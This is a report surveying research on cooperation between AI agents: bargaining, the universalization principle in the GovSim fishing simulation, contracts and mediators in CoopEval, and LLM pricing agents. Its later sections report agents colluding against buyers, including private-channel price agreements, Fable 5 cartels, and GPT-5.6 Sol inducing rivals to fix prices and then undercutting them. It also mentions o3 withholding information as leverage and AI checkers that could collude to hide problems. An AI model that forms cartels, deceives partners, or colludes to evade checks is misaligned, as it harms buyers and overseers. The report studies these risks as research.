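|---|---|---|
| First agent should hold out if its chance of winning is above | 42% | 94% |
| Second agent should hold out if its chance of winning is above | 40% | 87.5% |

These thresholds assume that an agent can always give in, and that both agents get nothing if neither does. In the second dispute, an agent loses so little by giving in that it needs to be very confident the other will do so before it risks a breakdown. The thresholds don't help if a developer or an early commitment has already fixed an agent's rule.

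DiGiovanni and colleagues' method limits the regress in another way. If the programs' lists share several improvements, the players need a rule for choosing one. Their interests don't conflict over this rule, because each player can adjust its list to get the same result under a different rule. They only have to use the same rule, and a convention is enough for that. They still have to bargain over how to divide gains above the guaranteed minimum.

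Torges also thinks it possible that advanced agents could reason their way to principles that both find acceptable, but he doubts that training will reliably produce agents that do this. The bargaining studies described earlier, in which more reasoning didn't help and o3 held back information as leverage, give some reason for that doubt.

Torges expects developers to agree more easily than their agents will, because developers know less about which rule would favour them. Suppose two developers have to choose one of the three deals before they know which position their agents will be in, and each position is equally likely. Deal A is then worth 7 on average to each developer, B 6 and C 5, so both prefer A. The dispute about fairness becomes a game with a single best outcome, like Hi-Lo. But once the positions are known, the developer whose agent gets 2 will wish it had chosen differently,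 so the agreement has to be binding.

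## Is it better to give agents a principle or to change the rules they meet under?

Two developers who choose a deal before they know their agents' positions need a principle they both accept and a way to make the agreement binding. Most proposals for getting AI agents to cooperate rely mainly on one or the other. Some give agents a principle to follow, while others change the conditions under which agents meet so that even a selfish agent does better by cooperating.

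### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Universalization, the principle that researchers have tested most directly in AI agents, means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) point out that this question, taken literally, would make it wrong to become a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. They think people instead ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. By that test, becoming a dentist is acceptable, because everyone already feels free to become one and few people do.

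On this version, the answer depends on how many people want to do the thing. Suppose 20 people fish in a lake and a new hook lets each of them catch more, but the fish will die out if more than seven people use it. Using the hook is fine if three people are interested, but if fifteen are, it is wrong even for the first person who tries it, although one hook does no harm. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), a review, describes experiments with a similar story, in which adults' and children's moral judgements were consistent with this reasoning. According to MIT News, children as young as four can reason this way.

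The revised question works in the dentist example because people want different jobs. Like Roemer's Kantian test, it doesn't help two agents that both want the same server.

### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested universalization in their GovSim simulation. Five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see each other's catches and can discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The simulation lasts twelve months, or until fewer than 5 tons are left.

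The five agents can each take 10 tons from a full lake every month, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If each takes 12 instead, the lake holds 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the third month's catch empties it. Each agent then has 32 tons in total, instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year. Yet each has an incentive to take a little more than its share. An agent that takes an extra ton from a full lake keeps all of it. The group then has to catch two tons less the next month to let the lake recover, but that agent's share of the loss is only 0.4 tons.

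GPT-4o, the best model at the time, kept the resource from collapsing for the full year in 8 of 15 runs (53%). Five of those runs used the lake, and the other ten used a pasture or a river. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in every lake run, while most of the other models never reached a full year in any setting.

To test universalization, the researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory, a warning that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups then survived four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. Efficiency, the share of the largest sustainable harvest that a group achieved, rose by 24 percentage points. These averages exclude two cases in which the agents survived the full year without the warning. On the lake, groups running the small model Claude 3 Haiku went from collapsing after one month to surviving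 all twelve.

### The principle or the number?

The added sentence made agents think about everyone doing the same thing, but it also told them the sustainable limit, which many of these models couldn't reliably work out. In separate tests, models that calculated the limit more accurately tended to survive longer in the simulation. When models had to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. Some groups may have survived just because the sentence gave them the limit.

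GPT-4o's results on the lake support this explanation. Its groups survived the full year even without the extra sentence, but they fished so cautiously that each agent caught only 71 tons of a possible 120. With the sentence, each caught about 117. Learning the true limit would lead cautious agents to catch more, which one wouldn't expect from a principle against greed.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiment with three runs per setup. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months with or without the sentence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without it and twelve with it, while two Llama 2 models collapsed after a month either way. Because the replication used the same sentence, including the number, it confirms the effect but doesn't show why it occurs.

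No later study seems to have compared agents given only the number with agents given only the question. Theory of Scene, the method for dividing work by role, also raised gains in GovSim, but its instructions combined several kinds of advice. The clinic agents improved greatly with practical booking instructions that contained no moral principle.

Curvo and colleagues also replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to remove, keeping the mathematics the same. GPT-4o-mini and four other models that had failed in the fishing version then lasted the full year in every run, without being given the universalization sentence. These models could evidently cooperate when the problem looked like sharing chores, so a developer might get a similar improvement by describing the task differently.

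### Partners without the principle

A principle that works well among copies may fail when other agents don't follow it. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit. The number of groups that survived the year fell from eight out of fifteen to five. That is weak evidence by itself, but the average gain per agent also fell by nearly half, from 66 units to 35. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first and less after talking with the others. None of these groups was given the universalization sentence, so we don't know whether it would have made them more robust.

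In the replication's mixed groups, survival depended on the number of such partners. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent survived the year in all three runs. With two GPT-4o-mini agents the group survived once, and with three it never did. The GPT-4o-mini agents lowered their catches after the first discussion, but all the agents had to choose the first month's catch before talking. By the time they agreed on a limit, the lake was often too depleted to recover.

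### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Letting agents talk is a change in the rules, and it helped in GovSim. When Piatti and colleagues prevented four of the better models from communicating, the agents overused the resource by about 22% more. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, each agent still scores higher by defecting, even if the agents can talk first.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four stronger changes to the rules, which they call cooperation mechanisms. The agents were told to maximize their own points, and the mechanisms were meant to make cooperation the best way to do that. Tewolde argues that a platform open to everyone's agents can't rely on prosocial prompts, because some agents may not have one or may stop following it under pressure to perform.

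With a contract, players agree beforehand on transfers of points that depend on what they do. For example, two players in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma could agree that anyone who defects gives the other 3 points.

| With a fine of 3 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating now earns 3 points whatever the partner does, while defecting earns at most 2. Any fine above 2 points makes cooperating always the better choice. The contract also protects cooperators, because a partner that defects has to compensate them.

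Mediation lets players delegate their choice to a third party, the mediator, which follows a rule that everyone can read in advance. A good rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if both players have delegated and to defect if only one has. If both delegate, each gets 3. If only one does, the mediator defects for it, so it gets what it would have got by defecting itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than choosing alone. The result resembles two programs that cooperate only with identical code, but neither player has to read the other's program.

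Repeating the game with the same players lets each respond to what the other has done. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Two such players can expect to play five rounds and get 15 points each. Against such a player, one that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 9. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

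Reputation works in a similar way, but players change partners after each round and can see a new partner's record. A simple record can be ambiguous, because a partner that defected last time may have been cheating or punishing someone who had cheated others. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested one version that showed only the partner's own recent games and another that also showed the records of its past partners, their partners, and so on.

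### What the theorem leaves open

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in theory. If some combination of actions gives every player strictly more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium in which the players get those higher payoffs. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. Players would be willing to carry out the threats that sustain these equilibria, though for reputation this result requires the fuller record. With the simpler record, the proof has to allow threats that players might not want to carry out.

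The proof has the same structure for each mechanism. Players do their part in the better combination as long as everybody else does, and go back to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. For contracts and mediators, they also reject every proposal except the one that supports the better combination.

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but it doesn't provide a way for agents to reach it. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect, because a contract takes effect only if all the players accept it. In the Battle of the Sexes, both matches give each player more than the 4.1 points they average when they randomise, so the theorem applies to both, and the players still have to decide which one their contract should support.

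Contracts make Hi-Lo easier. If a player who chooses Lo has to give the other player more than 1 point, Hi is the better choice whatever the other player does. Both players should want such a contract, but they have to agree on the same one.

In CoopEval, the platform helps agents settle on a single contract or mediator. Each agent proposes one, then votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and the platform breaks ties at random. Without the vote and the tie-break, agents facing several similar mediators might delegate to different ones, just as strangers might choose different levers when nine are equally good.

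### How the models did

The experiment covered six models, namely Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two. They made more than 50,000 decisions in five games. The main scores average four of them, with 0 meaning that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the pricing game, each of two sellers gains by slightly undercutting the other. The table converts the average payoffs in each game to the same scale.

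| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Pricing game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.801 |

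Much of the lead for contracts comes from the public goods game, the only one with three players. In the trust game, repetition did best. In their written reasoning, the agents mostly cited their own payoff and what the other players would rationally do, so these models understood that cooperating could serve a selfish goal.

A group often needed only one good proposal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the partner did. Agents usually accepted the winning contract, but GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why mediation scored lower than contracts.

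In the fifth game, a Stag Hunt, the ranking was almost reversed. The average payoff was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. This makes some sense, because a hunter only needs confidence that its partner will hunt stag, and a record of past hunts can provide that. Contracts may have added complications that the weaker models handled badly. The best mechanism therefore seems to depend on whether agents lack trust or have a reason to cheat.

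### Why a longer record can hurt

In the four dilemmas, the fuller record did worse than the simpler one, although theory suggests it should help. With reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their reasoning, more than with any other mechanism. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet.

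Tewolde suggests that the agents may have struggled because they had no shared norm for reading the records. The proof for the fuller record uses such a norm. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to cooperate when all its partners are in good standing. An agent can therefore punish a cheat without losing its own standing. Agents that don't share this norm may treat every defection as a reason to defect themselves.

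Repetition can have the same problem. *The Memory Curse* reports that in 18 of 28 combinations of models and games, cooperation fell as agents saw more of their shared history. When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the record wasn't the main problem. They also trained Mistral 7B, a small model, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. With the longest history, this raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. The training examples came from only one of the four games, so the way the model learned to read a record carried over to the others. This suggests that a shared principle could make repetition and reputation work better.

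### When successful agents spread

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. They began with equal shares of the six models and let the more successful ones spread for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021, as GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, lost its share. The score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 0.999 with contracts and 1.000 with mediation. They couldn't test reputation this way, because its results depend on a changing set of partners.

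A major advantage of mechanisms over principles is that under a good mechanism, cooperating helps agents gain users, whereas agents that cooperate with defectors on principle tend to lose them. However, the models in the simulation didn't learn or change how they played, and the starting mix included several that proposed and accepted good contracts. If every agent had rejected all contracts and defected, none would have had a reason to change.

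### What it takes to set the rules

The CoopEval software collected every fine and carried out each mediator's rule exactly. Agents from different companies would need a shared platform, or some other body, that could enforce rules this reliably and observe what the agents do. A contract can fine an agent for taking too many fish because the catches are public, but it is harder to fine an agent for not looking hard enough for a fact that a colleague needed. Some harms are also difficult to compensate with a payment.

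Agents may also reject rules that would help them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built a version of GovSim in which agents write laws as short programs, vote on them and are then bound by them. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of groups that survived without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest setting, where the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents, lawmaking raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%.

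The agents had thought of one solution, removing a member. Across all settings, laws to remove a particular agent immediately were the second most common kind of proposal, but only 1.6% of them passed. In a separate test, voters approved one such law 8% of the time when a preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised survival in the harshest setting to only 15%. Starting the group with a shared reserve of 100 units raised survival there to 27.5%, mostly by letting all five agents stay.

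A principle needs no platform, and agents can apply it in situations that no contract covers. It is therefore an easy option for a developer that runs all the agents, provided the agents have the facts they need to apply it. Among strangers with conflicting interests, an enforceable contract or mediator looks safer, because such mechanisms have worked even with agents instructed to be selfish. No published experiment seems to have compared a principle and a mechanism using the same agents and the same game.

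Agents could also use a principle to choose the rules. For example, they could propose contracts under which each player does best by helping to bring about a good outcome for everyone, and approve any contract that does this. An agent that follows this principle is fairly safe even when others don't, because a contract needs everyone's consent and, once in force, makes cooperating each player's best choice. In the Battle of the Sexes, two agents that follow it would approve both a football contract and a ballet contract, and the platform's random tie-break would give each an average of 8.5. But an agent that approved only the contract for its own favourite would win the vote every time and get 10, leaving a partner that followed the principle with 7.

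## Who bears the cost when agents cooperate?

A contract between agents can affect people who never agreed to it, since only the signers have to consent. Principles of cooperation have a similar weakness, because an agent can try to do what is best for "us" or "everyone" and still fail to consider the people its cooperation harms.

### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Each decides how many units to make, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. If one seller makes 4 units, the other earns q(8 − q) by making q units, and earns the most when q is also 4. Two competing sellers therefore make 4 units each.

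In a Kantian equilibrium, each seller chooses the quantity it would want both to choose. If both make q units, each earns q(12 − 2q), which is highest when q is 3. Team reasoners who want the highest total for the pair also make 3 units each.

The buyers' surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. In this market it is half the square of the number of units sold.

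| | Each makes 4 units | Each makes 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 6 |
| Each seller earns | 16 | 18 |
| Buyers' surplus | 32 | 18 |
| Total surplus | 64 | 54 |

By cooperating, the sellers gain 4 between them and the buyers lose 14. The sellers couldn't compensate the buyers out of what they gain.

For the sellers alone, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A seller that makes 4 units while the other makes 3 earns 20 and leaves the other with 15. Anything that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore hold a cartel together. Two FairBots would restrict output, and so would two sellers with a contract that fines either of them 3 for making a fourth unit. Principles of fairness don't help the buyers either, because making 3 units each maximizes the sellers' total earnings, the product of their earnings, and the earnings of whichever seller earns less.

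The sellers may regret restricting output if others copy them. Suppose there are many such markets, and the owners of each pair of sellers are buyers in the other markets. Each pair gains by restricting output, but if every pair does so, the total surplus falls from 64 to 54 in every market and people are worse off on average. The answer to "what if everyone did this?" is therefore a reason to form the cartel if "everyone" means these two sellers, but a reason against it if "everyone" means all sellers.

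### Pricing agents without an agreement

Economists worried about pricing software before language models could set prices. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple trial-and-error programs could learn to charge high prices without communicating. The programs punished a rival's price cut, then returned to the high price. Critics replied that such results might come from too little experimentation during learning. The programs also needed long, costly training, which made them impractical for most firms.

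Language models don't need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents could see past prices and their own sales, but they couldn't talk and didn't know that their rival was an AI. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest collusion.

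Prices still rose above the competitive level. Agents charged 1.69 on average when their prompt included a reminder that a lower price than their competitor's usually sells more. When the prompt instead included an instruction not to undermine profitability, they charged more, and their profits came close to a monopolist's. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, repeats the second test with GPT-5.2. Those agents charged 1.79 on average, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but their profits rose only 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

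Fear of a price war explains part of this. Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. The agent then raised its price by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A plan to undercut the competitor lowered the price by about as much. They also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make a future price war less of a deterrent. Prices hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

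Sellers can lose as well as buyers when agents cooperate. In repeated auctions between two bidders, agents that were reminded that low bids save money often bid well below what the item was worth to them, at the auctioneer's expense.

Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents, which had identical wholesale costs and set prices to maximize their own profits. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", where "everyone" evidently meant the sellers. Those without one used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

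The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion. The price matching is weaker evidence, because competing sellers of the same product would also end up charging the same price. To distinguish collusion from competition, we would need to know how far that price is above cost, which Anthropic's account doesn't give.

Real markets provide some evidence too. A study of German petrol stations found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

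### When sellers use different models

The agents in most of these experiments ran on the same model, which might make it easier for them to settle on a price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set to reason as little as possible. The agents couldn't communicate. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds.

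In the table, sellers score 0 if they earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn what a monopolist would. Buyers score 1 if they do as well as under competition and 0 if they do as badly as under a monopoly.

| Models running the four sellers | Sellers' score | Buyers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 0.76 |
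| GPT only | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Mixing different models does not reliably protect buyers. Buyers did almost as well as under competition when all four models were in the market, but with two different models they could do as badly as under a monopoly.

The GPT sellers earned little because of overpricing, not competition. Their prices usually drifted so high that many buyers stopped buying, so both sides lost. Something similar happened in 4 of the 20 Gemini runs, where prices froze at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

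The sellers that pushed prices up earned less than their competitors. Markets with only DeepSeek sellers had an average price of 1.51, and replacing two of them with Gemini sellers raised the average to 1.82. But the DeepSeek sellers in the mixed markets charged about six cents less than the Gemini sellers and earned more.

### Counting the buyers

One answer is to count affected outsiders as part of the group. Suppose the two sellers in the first example choose their total output Q to maximize their joint earnings plus v times the buyers' surplus. They then choose Q = 12/(2 − v). If v is 0, they make 6 units, as a cartel would. If v is 1/2, they make 8, the same as competing sellers. If v is 1, they make 12 and the price falls to zero. Total surplus is then 72, the highest possible, but all of it goes to the buyers.

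Few sellers would choose an agent that sets v to 1. A single such agent would also leave a selfish rival with nothing, because it would always raise total output to 12.

Buyers could solve this by joining the contract. If they paid the sellers 36 in total to make 12 units, each seller would get 18, the same as in the cartel, and the buyers would keep 36, twice what they get under the cartel. So the cartel is a coordination failure once the buyers count as players. But somebody would have to organize the buyers, each of whom would rather let the others pay. One way to avoid this problem is to charge each buyer a membership fee for the right to buy at a low price.

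Agents would also have to know how much outsiders lose, but the pricing agents in these experiments never saw how demand depended on price. A rule that no outsider may end up worse off would forbid ordinary competition unless it specified which harms count. If a second seller enters a monopolist's market, for example, the monopolist's earnings drop from 36 to 16, although total surplus rises from 54 to 64.

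*Institutional AI* (2026) tested two ways to prevent collusion between agents in two-firm markets, a ban in the prompt and outside enforcement. According to Lee, enforcement reduced collusion but the ban didn't.

### What competition law can reach

Competition law protects buyers, but it generally requires proof of an agreement. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech on criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department, Glad argued that collusion can be a crime even when it is carried out through software. Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* explains that prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed. Epstein Becker Green's *Remarks Provide DOJ Viewpoint on Algorithmic Collusion and Possible Criminal Liability* says one sign of an agreement would be an understanding among competitors that their private data will help set each other's prices.

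Agents that agree on minimum prices in a private channel leave written evidence, but it is less clear whether a court would treat their agreement as one between the firms using them. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that courts haven't yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. If agents only watch each other's public prices, there may be no agreement for a court to find.

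The firms may not know that anything is wrong. Fish and colleagues imagine a cautious merchant who asks a model whether it would help sellers collude. When they asked ChatGPT this in 2024, it answered that it wouldn't, although GPT-4 agents had priced well above the competitive level in their experiment. Lee's results also make it harder for a regulator to decide whom to hold responsible, because the seller that raised prices first may gain less than one that only followed.

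Newer rules deal mainly with shared software and data. A California law in effect since January 2026 covers "common" pricing algorithms, which Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* defines as algorithms that have at least two users and draw on competitors' data. But a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may forbid little that wasn't already illegal, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*. A November 2025 Justice Department settlement bars RealPage's pricing software from using detailed real-time pricing data, according to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*. That restriction wouldn't stop agents that need only public prices to cooperate.

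### Asking who benefits

Tewolde argues that researchers should also evaluate who benefits from cooperation and who bears its costs. He proposes that each mechanism come with a card listing its requirements, performance and known safety failures, like the cards AI companies publish for their models. His group is also studying whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without making harmful collusion easier.

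In CoopEval's pricing game, contracts greatly raised the sellers' score. If the buyers had been real, those contracts could have been price-fixing agreements.

A model's willingness to help its partners also poorly predicts how it will treat outsiders. In Malenfant's experiment, Claude Fable 5 nearly always helped a scripted partner even though this left it worse off. Yet Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations.

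An evaluation has to measure the effect on buyers directly, because sellers' profits alone would be misleading, as Lee's GPT markets show. This is easy in a simulation, where the researcher wrote the demand formula, but a real platform would have to estimate demand. Results also depend on the prompt, so a model that competes in the test may not compete when it follows a merchant's own instructions. And the harm may come from outside the group of sellers. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of buyers' AI shopping agents.

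### Failures worth keeping

If agents can't reliably take outsiders into account, it may be better if some of their attempts to cooperate fail. When the two sellers fail to cooperate, they lose 4 and the buyers gain 14. Competition law deliberately keeps firms in this kind of Prisoner's Dilemma. The same argument applies to AI systems that check each other's work and might cooperate to hide problems.

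But a failed cartel doesn't always help buyers much. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Andon Labs simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. The drinks cost them $1.50 each. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then lowered its own price to $2.14, according to a news report quoted by Reece (2026). That saved its customers one cent per drink. Buyers would gain substantially only if the others responded with real price cuts. An agent that breaks its promises is also a bad partner when cooperation is useful, so agents that refuse price-fixing deals would be better.

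It is hard to make agents worse at harmful coordination without also making them worse at useful coordination. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* notes that skill at making matching choices can help firms collude. A platform can more easily limit what sellers' agents can do, for example by giving them no private channel. Hiding their prices from each other would be harder, because buyers need to see prices to compare them, and a seller's agent could pose as a buyer.
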